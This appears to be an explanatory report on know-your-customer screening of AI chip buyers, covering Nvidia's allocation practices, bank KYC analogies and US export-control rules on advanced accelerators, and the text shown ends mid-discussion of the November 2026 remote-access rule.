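# Know-your-customer screening of AI chip buyers, and its use in compute governance

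## How AI chips reach their users, and what "know your customer" means

Know-your-customer screening, or KYC, means establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with a product before supplying it. Banks developed the practice to keep criminal money out of their accounts. Companies that sell or rent AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, now ask their customers similar questions. They do so partly because accelerators are scarce and vendors such as Nvidia and AMD have to decide who gets them, and partly to comply with US export law. That law, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), bars certain buyers, above all Chinese ones, from getting the most powerful chips without a licence. Some researchers would also use KYC to find out who is training the largest AI models and to have some means of stopping them.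 This idea is part of compute governance, the use of control over computing power ("compute") to learn about, steer or limit AI development.

Screening can achieve more when a seller can see further along the supply chain from the factory to the person using the chip.

### From the designer to the tenant

Nvidia designs accelerators but has no production plants. It leaves fabrication to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, or "foundry" (Fortune, 2024). Other firms supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor and the packaging that joins the two. TSMC knows whose design it is making and in what quantity, but it has no dealings with whoever will run the chip.

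The processor then goes to a server maker, which installs it in a machine with other processors. The server maker knows Nvidia and the party that ordered the machine. A hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft or Amazon, may order directly. A smaller firm more often buys through a distributor or system integrator, and each reseller adds another sale in which the seller may know little more than the next buyer's name and delivery address.

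The company that owns a data centre need not own the chips inside it. The building's owner knows who leases the space and how much electricity they use. The chips may belong to a cloud provider, which rents out computing power. Newer providers that rent out mainly AI chips are called neoclouds. The provider knows its customers at least as account holders, and because it bills by the hour, it also knows how much computing each one uses. A customer can sublet the capacity or build a service on top of it, and then only that customer knows the end user.

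A vendor's "customer" is often a company that will never run the chip. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) calls those who buy from it "direct customers". These are distributors, server makers and system integrators, along with some cloud providers and AI developers. "Indirect customers" buy Nvidia's products through the direct ones, and include cloud providers, neoclouds, AI developers, ordinary companies and public bodies. Nvidia assigns revenue to countries by the direct customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. On that basis, $27.0 billion of the quarter's $96.2 billion came from Taiwan, which is a poor guide to where the chips are running. The Taiwan figure is most likely so large because many contract server makers have their headquarters there.

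A vendor can still know who its indirect customers are. TechSpot reported that Nvidia had disclosed two indirect customers that each contributed more than 10% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025, buying mainly through its direct customers A and B. Nvidia must have traced the systems through the intermediary to the buyer to disclose this, and it has good reason to do so when a buyer is worth billions. When a distributor resells a few dozen servers in another country, the vendor depends largely on the information the distributor passes along.

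A vendor sometimes knows who will use its chips because it has a financial stake in the project. At a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, SB Energy is the landlord, OpenAI will take 20-year leases, and Nvidia guarantees part of the lease and power payments, up to $105 billion. Nvidia knows the user there because it stands to lose money if the user fails to pay. The user is less clear in Nvidia's newer arrangement with some neoclouds. The neocloud buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity on it, typically for six years, but the neocloud may withdraw that capacity and sell it to third parties at better rates. Nvidia then rents only the capacity that the neocloud doesn't sell to others, and the neocloud chooses those other users.

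Even most developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, do not own the chips on which they train and run those models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the supply of computing power. A developer that owns chips may also share them with other users. Google's chips, for example, serve its Google DeepMind laboratory, other internal work and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026 the group published separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

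### What banks do, and what a chip seller can copy

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) examined which of banks' know-your-customer practices could be adopted by companies that rent out computing power. US banks' duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bank must identify its customers, assess the risk each one poses, check higher-risk customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). When a customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner, which is any individual who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it.

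A seller of chips can copy some of this better than the rest.

| Element of KYC | In a bank | In a sale of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Record the customer's name, address and tax number | The same, plus proof of incorporation and a list of directors |
| Verify | Check the details against documents and registries | The same |
| Find the owner | Trace the people who control the company | The same, and trace the chain of companies up to the ultimate parent |
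| Understand the purpose | Ask what the account is for and compare later activity | Ask what the chips are for and compare the answer with the buyer's business and site |
| Monitor | Watch transactions as they pass through the account | Little after delivery, unless a contract, an inspection or a technical device provides for it |
| Report | File suspicious-activity reports with FinCEN | Tell BIS about a suspicious order; later misuse may never come to the seller's notice |

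The last two rows are the weak ones because a chip seller gives up control of the goods, whereas a bank keeps control of the account and can freeze it at any time. Egan and Heim call export controls on chips blunt because nobody can take a chip back or control what it does once it is abroad. A cloud provider is much more like a bank, since it keeps the hardware, meters its use and can cut a customer off.

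Even a cloud provider has trouble telling what a customer is using its chips for. Training a model and serving it to users both take intensive computing, and the two can look alike from outside. Providers also promise privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Hardware sellers have one small advantage. A large cluster needs floor space, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so a buyer who has none of these probably won't use the chips as claimed.

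The banks' record is a reason for modest expectations. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored them. A $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split their money into smaller sums, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Shell companies were still a problem for FinCEN decades later. A chip buyer could similarly split an order among several front companies, and a customer renting compute could split a training run among several providers. Banks have far more help against evasion than chip sellers do. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards across countries, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through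 the Egmont Group. Even so, compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

### Commercial, legal and safety questions

Sellers can question a buyer for commercial, legal or safety reasons, and an answer that is enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

A chip vendor's revenue depends on whether buyers will pay for the chips and put them to good use, so it has good reason to check this carefully. Nvidia tells its investors that customers may postpone purchases because they lack data centres or capital, and that less-capitalized companies may struggle to finance large projects. A buyer can satisfy the vendor with purchase orders, proof of funding and a building with power.

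The legal question is whether a buyer may have these chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) that a US licence requirement generally depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. The relevant evidence therefore concerns ownership, location and intended use. The firm stresses that enforcement reaches beyond manufacturers and exporters to freight forwarders, data-centre operators, cloud providers and banks, so several parties may ask the same buyer about the same shipment. Sellers have mixed incentives because checking a buyer too closely may lose them the sale, while checking too little risks a penalty.

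The safety question is whether a particular buyer should train a particular model. The answer depends on what the model might be able to do, how the developer tests it, and how well the developer guards it against theft and misuse. Company registers and bank references don't show any of this. Egan and Heim propose a modest start in which cloud providers would identify customers whose compute use passes a set threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. If safe-development practices became mandatory, the same check could confirm that customers follow them. Vendors have little commercial reason to do even this much, and judging a model's dangers takes expertise they don't need to sell hardware.

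Suppose a well-funded American laboratory with no foreign owners orders 50,000 accelerators for a finished data centre in Texas. It passes the commercial and legal checks, but the vendor has learned nothing about the model it will train. A university group in a restricted country may fail the legal check although its project is harmless. The same item on the questionnaire can also matter for different reasons. The address of the data centre matters commercially because the site must have power, and legally because of the country it is in. It matters very little for safety, except that an inspector would know where to go.

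### Why compute attracts regulators

The argument for governing AI development through chips is that they are physical, countable and sold by few firms. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere at almost no cost. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, as Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes, and has to sit in a building with a large power supply. Developers of the most capable models need many accelerators. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the compute used for training had grown 55 million-fold since 2010 by the time they wrote. A government could therefore, in principle, count a laboratory's chips even if it cannot judge the laboratory's ideas. Egan and Heim acknowledge that the argument has limits, because some specialised models that need little compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and better algorithms lower the compute that a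 given result requires.

US export controls measure a chip's performance by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip still commonly used as a yardstick, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about the same in either format.

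TPP measures the speed of a chip, while the size of a training run is the total number of operations, which is speed times the number of chips times how long they run. Ten thousand H100s working for 30 days at their full 8-bit rate would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, though a real run would achieve only part of that. The same chips could do ten such runs one after another, or none, so a vendor can't tell from what it shipped what anyone trained.

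*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July 2026 tally of more than 60 very large AI data centres, running or under construction. Their capacity equals about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so counting the chips at these sites would still miss nearly three-quarters of the total. Global AI computing capacity has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

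The supply side is more concentrated. Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026 and Google for 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals, and SK Hynix of South Korea is Nvidia's main source of high-bandwidth memory. Even thorough screening of buyers by Nvidia would not cover Google's chips, which make up a good part of the world's new compute.

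Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Vendors can easily identify these companies. The harder cases are among other buyers, and sales to them are growing faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that in the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers rose 71% on the year to $60.1 billion, while revenue from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises rose 195% to $47.5 billion.

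All of these buyers are competing for too few chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said on the November earnings call that demand still exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April to $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion at the end of October, and that the latest increase was mainly for multiyear memory contracts. While the shortage lasts, a vendor can turn away a buyer who won't answer its questions and sell the same chips to another.

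## How vendors ration scarce chips: orders, plans, workloads and site readiness

In September 2023, when demand for Nvidia's H100 far exceeded supply, Kress told analysts at a Citigroup technology conference how the company chose among buyers. According to *Need Some H100 GPUs?* (2023), a report on her remarks in the supercomputing trade publication HPCwire, money alone was not enough. Nvidia also considered the customer's plan, purpose and workload, meaning the computing jobs it would run, and wanted a purchase order and a site that could take the hardware. HPCwire gave two reasons for the screening, neither related to export law or dangerous models: the work should suit the chip, and the buyer should be a good steward of it.

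In later accounts of how it allocates chips, Nvidia still mentions orders and site readiness but says much less about what the chips are for. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said "we allocate fairly" on an earnings call in February 2024 (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia works out a forecast with each customer, the customer places an order, and Nvidia fills orders first in, first out. He said Nvidia may serve someone else first if the customer's data centre or some other component isn't ready.

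The difference matters for screening because in the 2023 account Nvidia judges what a customer intends to do with the chips, while in the 2026 account it mostly needs to know when the order was placed and whether the site is ready. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company suspected of favouritism has good reason to present its discretionary decisions as first come, first served.

### The purchase order

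A purchase order commits the customer to a stated quantity at a stated price. Without one, Huang told Patel, "all the talking in the world won't make a difference." He was responding to a story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk had begged him for chips over dinner. Huang said that the dinner took place but nobody begged, and that the two men only had to place an order.

Nvidia wants orders early because it has to commit to its own suppliers long before it can deliver. If customers then buy less than they forecast, Nvidia is left with the memory and factory capacity. Clay Pascal estimated in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023) that an H100 took about six months from the start of production until it was ready for sale. That industry account is based largely on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders. Nvidia's supply commitments have grown since then. In November 2026 it reported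 $390 billion of them, with $203 billion falling in its next fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware.

Vendors also have a sales motive for learning about customers' plans. Kress said that an order gave Nvidia insight into the customer's plans and Nvidia's role in them. *Need Some H100 GPUs?* pairs this with a remark by Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, that a vendor who understands a customer's plans can sell it more products. Nvidia also sells processors, networking and software to go with its accelerators, so it wants to know about buyers partly to sell them these products.

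A signed order with financing behind it is decent evidence that the buyer will pay, but weaker evidence that the buyer needs the chips. Customers who expect rationing ask for more than they want, which Robison gives as a reason Nvidia has to persuade them that it has no favourites. Pascal's August 2023 tally of demand for H100s came to about 432,000, but he warned that he had counted some chips twice, once for the cloud provider and again for the company that would rent them. He also described companies ordering chips they didn't yet need, for fear of getting none later.

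Some customers sold H100s they had already paid for after waiting times for Nvidia's AI chips fell from 8–11 months to 3–4, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPU customers 'offloading' chips, selling hard-to-buy excess AI GPU hardware*. Renting had reportedly become cheaper than owning. These sales don't suggest wrongdoing, but even when a buyer orders honestly, the vendor evidently can't be sure who will hold the chips a year later.

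Huang's pricing policy makes the problem worse. He told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and sticks to the price it has quoted, however high demand goes. (Pascal thought in 2023 that Nvidia was raising prices "to some extent".) If the quoted price is below what the market would pay, a place in the queue is worth money. Rental rates give some idea of how much. Kress said in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that rates for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). A buyer who gets chips at the quoted price can keep the gain from those higher rates. A vendor that won't auction its chips has to choose among buyers by means other than price, which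 gives buyers a reason to exaggerate their answers to its questions.

An order is poor evidence of a buyer's identity because it names the purchasing company, which may be a shell with a rich owner or just a server maker. Pascal found that customers bought even Nvidia's own DGX servers through server makers. Nvidia has separate procedures for checking buyers' identities, including the list of approved Asian customers it reportedly shortened in July 2026.

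### The plan and the workload

Hyperscalers discuss their plans with Nvidia regularly. On the February 2024 call, transcribed in Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, Kress said that Nvidia had worked with its large cloud customers for years, and that they discussed new clusters well ahead and shared their outlook for demand. Huang said that Nvidia, in return, shows them its product roadmap so that they know roughly what they will get and when. Nvidia can check a new forecast from such a customer against many earlier ones.

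A new neocloud has no such record and must produce documents instead. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* describes three things it needs: an "offtaker" (a customer under contract to rent the capacity), lenders and a data centre. Getting all three is difficult because data-centre operators want to see the offtaker and the loan before they will lease space. A neocloud that has them all has already persuaded several parties with money at risk, and a vendor can reasonably rely on their judgement. The offtake contract also names the first tenant, though not the next one, which makes it perhaps the most useful document in the file for anyone who wants to know who will use the chips. The contracts that Pascal described in 2023 ran for three years and were worth $10–50 million, for a few hundred to a few thousand chips.

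Capital has since become a larger part of the plan. In her commentary on the November 2026 results, Kress wrote that many neoclouds and frontier laboratories were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. She also said that Nvidia considers how much capital its partners have when deciding whether to help finance a project.

Nvidia has sometimes wanted to know the end user for its own reasons. According to Pascal, each cloud provider had an allocation but could get more by naming a customer Nvidia found exciting. His example was Microsoft's Azure asking for 10,000 H100s for the start-up Inflection rather than for its cloud in general. Nvidia wanted to know the end customer "as much as possible", he wrote, and preferred famous brands and start-ups with strong pedigrees. His account is second-hand and three years old, but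 it is consistent with Huang's remarks on the 2024 call, where he spoke of getting a "twofer" by allocating chips to a cloud provider and bringing it the customer at the same time.

If Pascal was right, a cloud provider has already given a vendor the names of some tenants, without any law requiring it, because doing so got the provider more chips. That is encouraging for anyone who wants vendors to screen tenants, but the method covers only chips that the cloud provider has earmarked for a particular customer. Huang told Patel that most of the Nvidia hardware at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle serves those companies' outside customers, and Nvidia has no single name to ask for when that hardware goes into a general pool. A preference for famous names is also a poor safety test, because it favours well-connected laboratories, which can still be careless.

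The workload question is partly a technical check, because the equipment a buyer orders limits what it can plausibly claim. In 2023, by Pascal's account, start-ups fine-tuning an existing model ordered dozens of H100s or perhaps a few hundred, while those training a model from scratch ordered thousands. The second group also wanted InfiniBand, a fast network technology sold by Nvidia, to make the chips work as one machine. One cloud executive told Pascal that the only requests he saw for lesser chips were for inference, the running of a finished model, on a single chip or server. A vendor would therefore have had reason to question a buyer who ordered 4,000 H100s with InfiniBand and said it wanted to run a small chatbot.

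The equipment list is probably a weaker sign now of whether a customer plans to train models. Nvidia's current Rubin system combines the processors and the fast network that connects them in one rack, so customers get that network whether or not they plan to do any training.

Nvidia learns far more about some workloads after the sale. Huang described the number of engineers it has assigned to AI laboratories as "insane". They tune the laboratories' software to the chips, and he said it was not unusual for a model to run 50% faster, or two or three times as fast, afterwards. To do this, they must know in some detail how the laboratory's programs run. But they are looking for wasted time, and a model's speed does not show whether it could help someone build a weapon.

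Nvidia's *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads* describes a marketplace the company has built for smaller tenants. A company that needs computing power signs in with a work email address, picks a chip, a region and dates, and submits the exact capacity it wants. Cloud providers certified by Nvidia then accept or decline the request. Nvidia says it verifies access on both sides, so it comes into contact with tenants it would otherwise never meet. But the steps it lists concern capacity and don't include a question about the workload's purpose. Nvidia also promises to use the data only for matching and contracting, which seems to rule out sharing it with anyone who wants to track large training runs.

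When a vendor asks what a buyer will use the chips for, a plan to train the largest model in the world is an excellent answer commercially. The work suits the hardware and needs a great many chips, and the customer will be back for more. A safety reviewer would want to look hardest at that same customer. A regulator could therefore use the information the vendor collects, but the vendor has an incentive to welcome the buyers whom the regulator would want to slow down.

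### Power, cooling and the state of the site

Readiness is the criterion that appears in every account. In 2023 Nvidia wanted to know whether the customer's installation could handle the H100's speed and heat. Huang asked on the 2024 call why Nvidia should allocate anything to a data centre that wasn't ready, and in 2026 he called the practice a way of "maximizing the throughput of our own factory". Kress said in November 2026 that land, power and buildings were critical.

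Take a buyer who orders 4,096 H100s. They come eight to a server, so there are 512 servers. At a peak draw of 10.2 kilowatts each, the servers need

512 × 10.2 kW ≈ 5,200 kW, or 5.2 megawatts,

before any cooling. If cooling and electrical losses add 30%, the site needs about 6.8 megawatts. At the price Pascal gave in 2023, $360,000 to $380,000 for an eight-chip server with support, the order comes to between $184 million and $195 million.

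A serious buyer at this scale can show a lease on a hall, a contract or letter for the power, a cooling design, and a date by which all of it will work. The vendor can check these with the landlord and the utility, neither of whom has much reason to lie for the buyer. A buyer who can't show that it has secured power is a poor commercial risk, because its chips will sit idle while interest accrues on the loan. It may also be a front that never intended to use the chips at the address it gave. The vendor can't tell whether it is a front from the missing power alone, since an honest start-up may order early to hold its place in the queue.

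The check works best on large, concentrated orders. If the same buyer spread its 512 servers over 32 addresses, each site would hold 16 and draw about 163 kilowatts, far less than the whole order would need at one site. Training one large model across all the sites would be hard, but that wouldn't matter to a buyer who wanted to resell the servers.

Vendors learn little from a site-readiness check about how the chips will be used, because a site needs the same power supply whether the chips train a model or answer customers' questions. The owner of a real building and power contract can also rent the chips to someone who could not legally buy them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was suspected of doing this.

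*NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds* (Nvidia, 2026) sets out detailed readiness requirements for "cloud partners" that supply computing capacity to Nvidia itself for its DGX Cloud service. Under the June 2026 edition, the network connection to the site and the software interface through which Nvidia would control the machines had to be working 12 weeks before the accelerators arrived. Eight weeks before arrival, the partner had to supply some ordinary servers for development work, fast storage, and the systems for copying data in. Nvidia could then load its data and try out its software, so that it would have work ready for the accelerators when they arrived.

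These requirements bind partners from which Nvidia rents. For the rest of the industry they are a reference, so a bank or university that buys a few racks does not have to meet them. They also change quickly. The September edition (Nvidia, 2026) adds a long list of operating rules and drops the 12-week and 8-week figures. Agreements for individual sites may now set schedules, but the data-copying systems must still be ready before the accelerators start up.

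Nvidia supplies automatic tests to check these requirements, and each block of the cluster (512 accelerators, for example) should perform within 5% of a target that Nvidia sets. Partners grade themselves on requirements that no test covers, and a review follows. Once the cluster is running, the partner must report every machine's hardware type and region, and whether it is in use. This data would be useful to an export inspector, but Nvidia gets it because it is the tenant, and only for the machines it rents. The document contains no rule about who owns the partner or who rents the rest of the building.

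Nvidia rents a substantial amount of capacity. Its commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). But Nvidia would presumably no longer be able to observe any machines that a neocloud took back to rent to others.

### Favoured customers

A vendor that decides who gets scarce chips can favour companies that serve its interests, and Pascal's account suggests that Nvidia may have done this. CoreWeave, a neocloud in which Nvidia had invested, was the first to offer H100s in 2023, after what Pascal says was an early allocation. He put its bookings at 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, compared with about 25,000 for Google's cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all developing their own AI chips, and Pascal suspected that Nvidia gave more generous allocations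 to clouds that were not. He labelled this as speculation, and CoreWeave may simply have ordered sooner.

Patel cited reports to Huang that Nvidia had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in CoreWeave, and had agreed to backstop CoreWeave by up to $6.3 billion. Huang didn't dispute the figures. He said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help, and that two other neoclouds, Nscale and Nebius, would not be where they are without it.

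Nvidia has since begun helping some customers get their sites ready. Nvidia (2026) is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the landlord of the Ohio campus where it guarantees OpenAI's lease and power payments, and will be the exclusive supplier of AI computing there. The campus's first phase is to supply 4.25 gigawatts to computing equipment, about 800 times the demand of the 4,096-chip cluster. In Australia, Nvidia (2026) is working with eight companies to add land, power and buildings, with up to 2 gigawatts due by 2027. Nvidia's commitments under deals with neoclouds stood at $32 billion in October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag. These depend on the partners raising the finance and installing the equipment on time, and Nvidia may reduce or cancel some of them if the partners don't.

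Site readiness is a neutral test if the vendor only observes which buyers have power and funding, but much less so if the vendor's guarantee is the reason one buyer has them and another does not. A neocloud without Nvidia's backing may lose its place to one with it, and Nvidia could truthfully say that the first one's data centre wasn't ready.

Huang replied to Patel that Nvidia doesn't pick winners, and that when it invests in one developer of AI models it tries to invest in all of them. He said he didn't trust himself to choose, because Nvidia had started out as one of about 60 graphics-chip companies and anyone would have ranked it the most likely to fail. He said Nvidia should do "as much as needed, as little as possible", and would rather leave lending to lenders. He also pointed out that rivals had made such investments first. Google and Amazon invested heavily in Anthropic early on,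 and Anthropic used their computing power in return. Nvidia was in no position to make such an investment and lost the business.

Google's position is arguably more awkward than Nvidia's, since its own laboratory competes with Anthropic and uses the same family of chips. Nvidia has a selfish reason to treat customers evenly, because those who feel cheated can pad their orders or buy elsewhere. But outsiders can't see the queue to check whether Nvidia fills orders first in, first out, and the threat to buy elsewhere is mainly available to the largest customers. Observer notes that some of Nvidia's biggest buyers have an alternative to its chips, while others can't buy its equipment without its financial backing.

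The second group has the least room to refuse Nvidia's questions, so Nvidia presumably knows the most about them. But Nvidia also has the most to lose if their answers reveal a problem. For example, if Nvidia has guaranteed a neocloud's lease and objects to a doubtful tenant that pays well, it risks having to pay on the guarantee.

Competition authorities have taken an interest in how chips are allocated. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report of February 2024 that regulators in the European Union and China had asked for information about its sales and its efforts to allocate supply. Such requests are an early step and establish no wrongdoing, but they suggest that screening buyers on safety grounds could be difficult for vendors. Competition regulators prefer a dominant seller to treat similar customers alike under rules it can state in advance. A vendor screening for safety would need discretion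 to refuse a customer that has the money and a finished building because of what that customer might train. The rejected customer could fairly ask whether safety was the real reason, especially if the chips then went to a company in which the vendor held shares. A refusal that export law requires is easier to defend, because the vendor did not choose the rule.

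## What US export law requires a seller to find out

Vendors that refuse buyers on export grounds do so under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations list advanced chips under the number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main test for 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled group of chips, is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

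The regulations still apply after the chips leave the United States. They cover exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", meaning a change of user or use inside one foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends them to chips made abroad with US technology. Such a chip stays under US jurisdiction after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). A server maker in Taipei that sells to a data centre in Malaysia therefore has much the same duties as an exporter in California.

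### What a seller "knows"

Some licence requirements apply whatever the seller believes. If a chip needs a licence for Malaysia, a company that ships it there without one has broken the law, even if it made an honest mistake. Other requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a forbidden user or be used for a forbidden purpose.

Under the regulations, a seller knows a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS may infer that awareness if the seller ignored facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more. Suppose a distributor in Singapore orders 200 servers, and the seller's engineer notices that everyone who asks technical questions about them works for a company in Shenzhen. The order form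 names only the distributor, but the seller now has reason to believe that the distributor is buying for someone else.

Under BIS's standing know-your-customer guidance, a supplement to the regulations, a seller who sees no red flags may generally rely on what the customer says, unless a specific rule requires more. A seller who sees a red flag must keep asking until it gets a satisfactory explanation. If it gets none, it must drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. BIS also warns sellers against "self-blinding", for example by telling sales staff not to discuss end use with customers. The warning is needed because a seller who may rely on what a customer says has a reason not to ask for details.

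Each wilful violation of the 2018 Act carries criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an order of 4,096 H100s at 2023 prices, twice the value is nearly $400 million. A vendor with Nvidia's revenue could pay that, but most resellers could not. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in US-controlled goods, which would probably put a chip distributor out of business.

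### Red flags

BIS has long published a list of red flags for exports of every kind. In May 2025 it issued further guidance on AI chips, with particular attention to new buyers and data centres. The main red flags from both documents are listed below.

| Red flag | What it may be evidence of |
|---|---|
| The buyer won't say what the chips are for or who will use them | A truthful answer would require a licence |
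| The chips don't fit the buyer's line of business | The buyer is acting for someone else |
| The buyer was founded, or began buying advanced chips, after the US controls of October 2022 | Someone set up the company to get around the controls |
| The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | The chips are going to another site |
| The order gives a freight forwarder as the final destination | The buyer is hiding where the chips will go next |
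| The buyer declines routine installation, training or maintenance | The seller's engineers would find the servers missing |
| The buyer offers cash for an expensive item that sellers usually finance | Someone outside the transaction is paying |

All of these warning signs have innocent explanations, and some are too common to be much use to a seller. Most neoclouds are young companies, so many honest buyers were founded after October 2022. A lack of power for the chips is better evidence, though not proof, because the seller can check it independently. Refusing installation is suspicious if the buyer has no engineers, but not if it is a hyperscaler that installs its own servers.

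Vendors' existing commercial screening adds to what they "know" in the legal sense. If a vendor's staff visit a site to check that it is ready and find an empty hall, the company has a red flag, whatever the purpose of the visit. A vendor that questions buyers closely to ration chips will therefore find it harder to claim ignorance later.

### The headquarters test

Under US export law, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5". This group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, by a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A buyer based in Singapore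 is therefore covered if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Below, "restricted countries" means the D:5 countries and Macau.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance document *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains why sellers became unsure whether the test still applied. The test took effect on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved the test for the most powerful chips into it. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, so a seller could reasonably wonder whether the older test had lapsed with them.

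BIS said in guidance on 31 May 2026 that its non-enforcement policy covered only chips for buyers without headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. Until further notice, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had. BIS probably added this because it thought some operators already had chips that the test covered.

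The test is clear but narrow because it depends on where the top company in the ownership chain has its headquarters. A firm with Chinese founders and a large minority of Chinese shareholders can pass if it is headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent company. To apply the test, a seller has to trace the whole ownership chain, often through countries whose company registers don't show it.

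### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a limited route for selling the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, directly to China. Sellers still need a licence, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

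Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the seller must certify that Chinese orders will not delay orders from US customers, allowing for normal lead times, or take foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for US users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. If the seller ships 600,000 H200s to those US customers, it can ship at most 300,000 to China and Macau, which is a third of the combined total. An independent third party in the United States must also test every shipment before export to confirm that the chips perform as stated in the licence application.

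The Chinese company that receives the chips must then run its own "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. This condition is much harder to enforce than the others, because BIS can compare shipment totals and read a test report but cannot easily see who logs in to a cluster in Shanghai. BIS has to rely on the Chinese company to turn away users whom the US government distrusts, some of whom may have close ties to the Chinese state.

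### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, the law seemed to let Chinese companies rent the chips that they could not buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the regulations did not cover companies providing computing capacity, because they sent the user no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there supplied computing to customers in China.

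*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Under the new section 744.24, a seller needs a licence if it has knowledge that its chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that gives or will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP".

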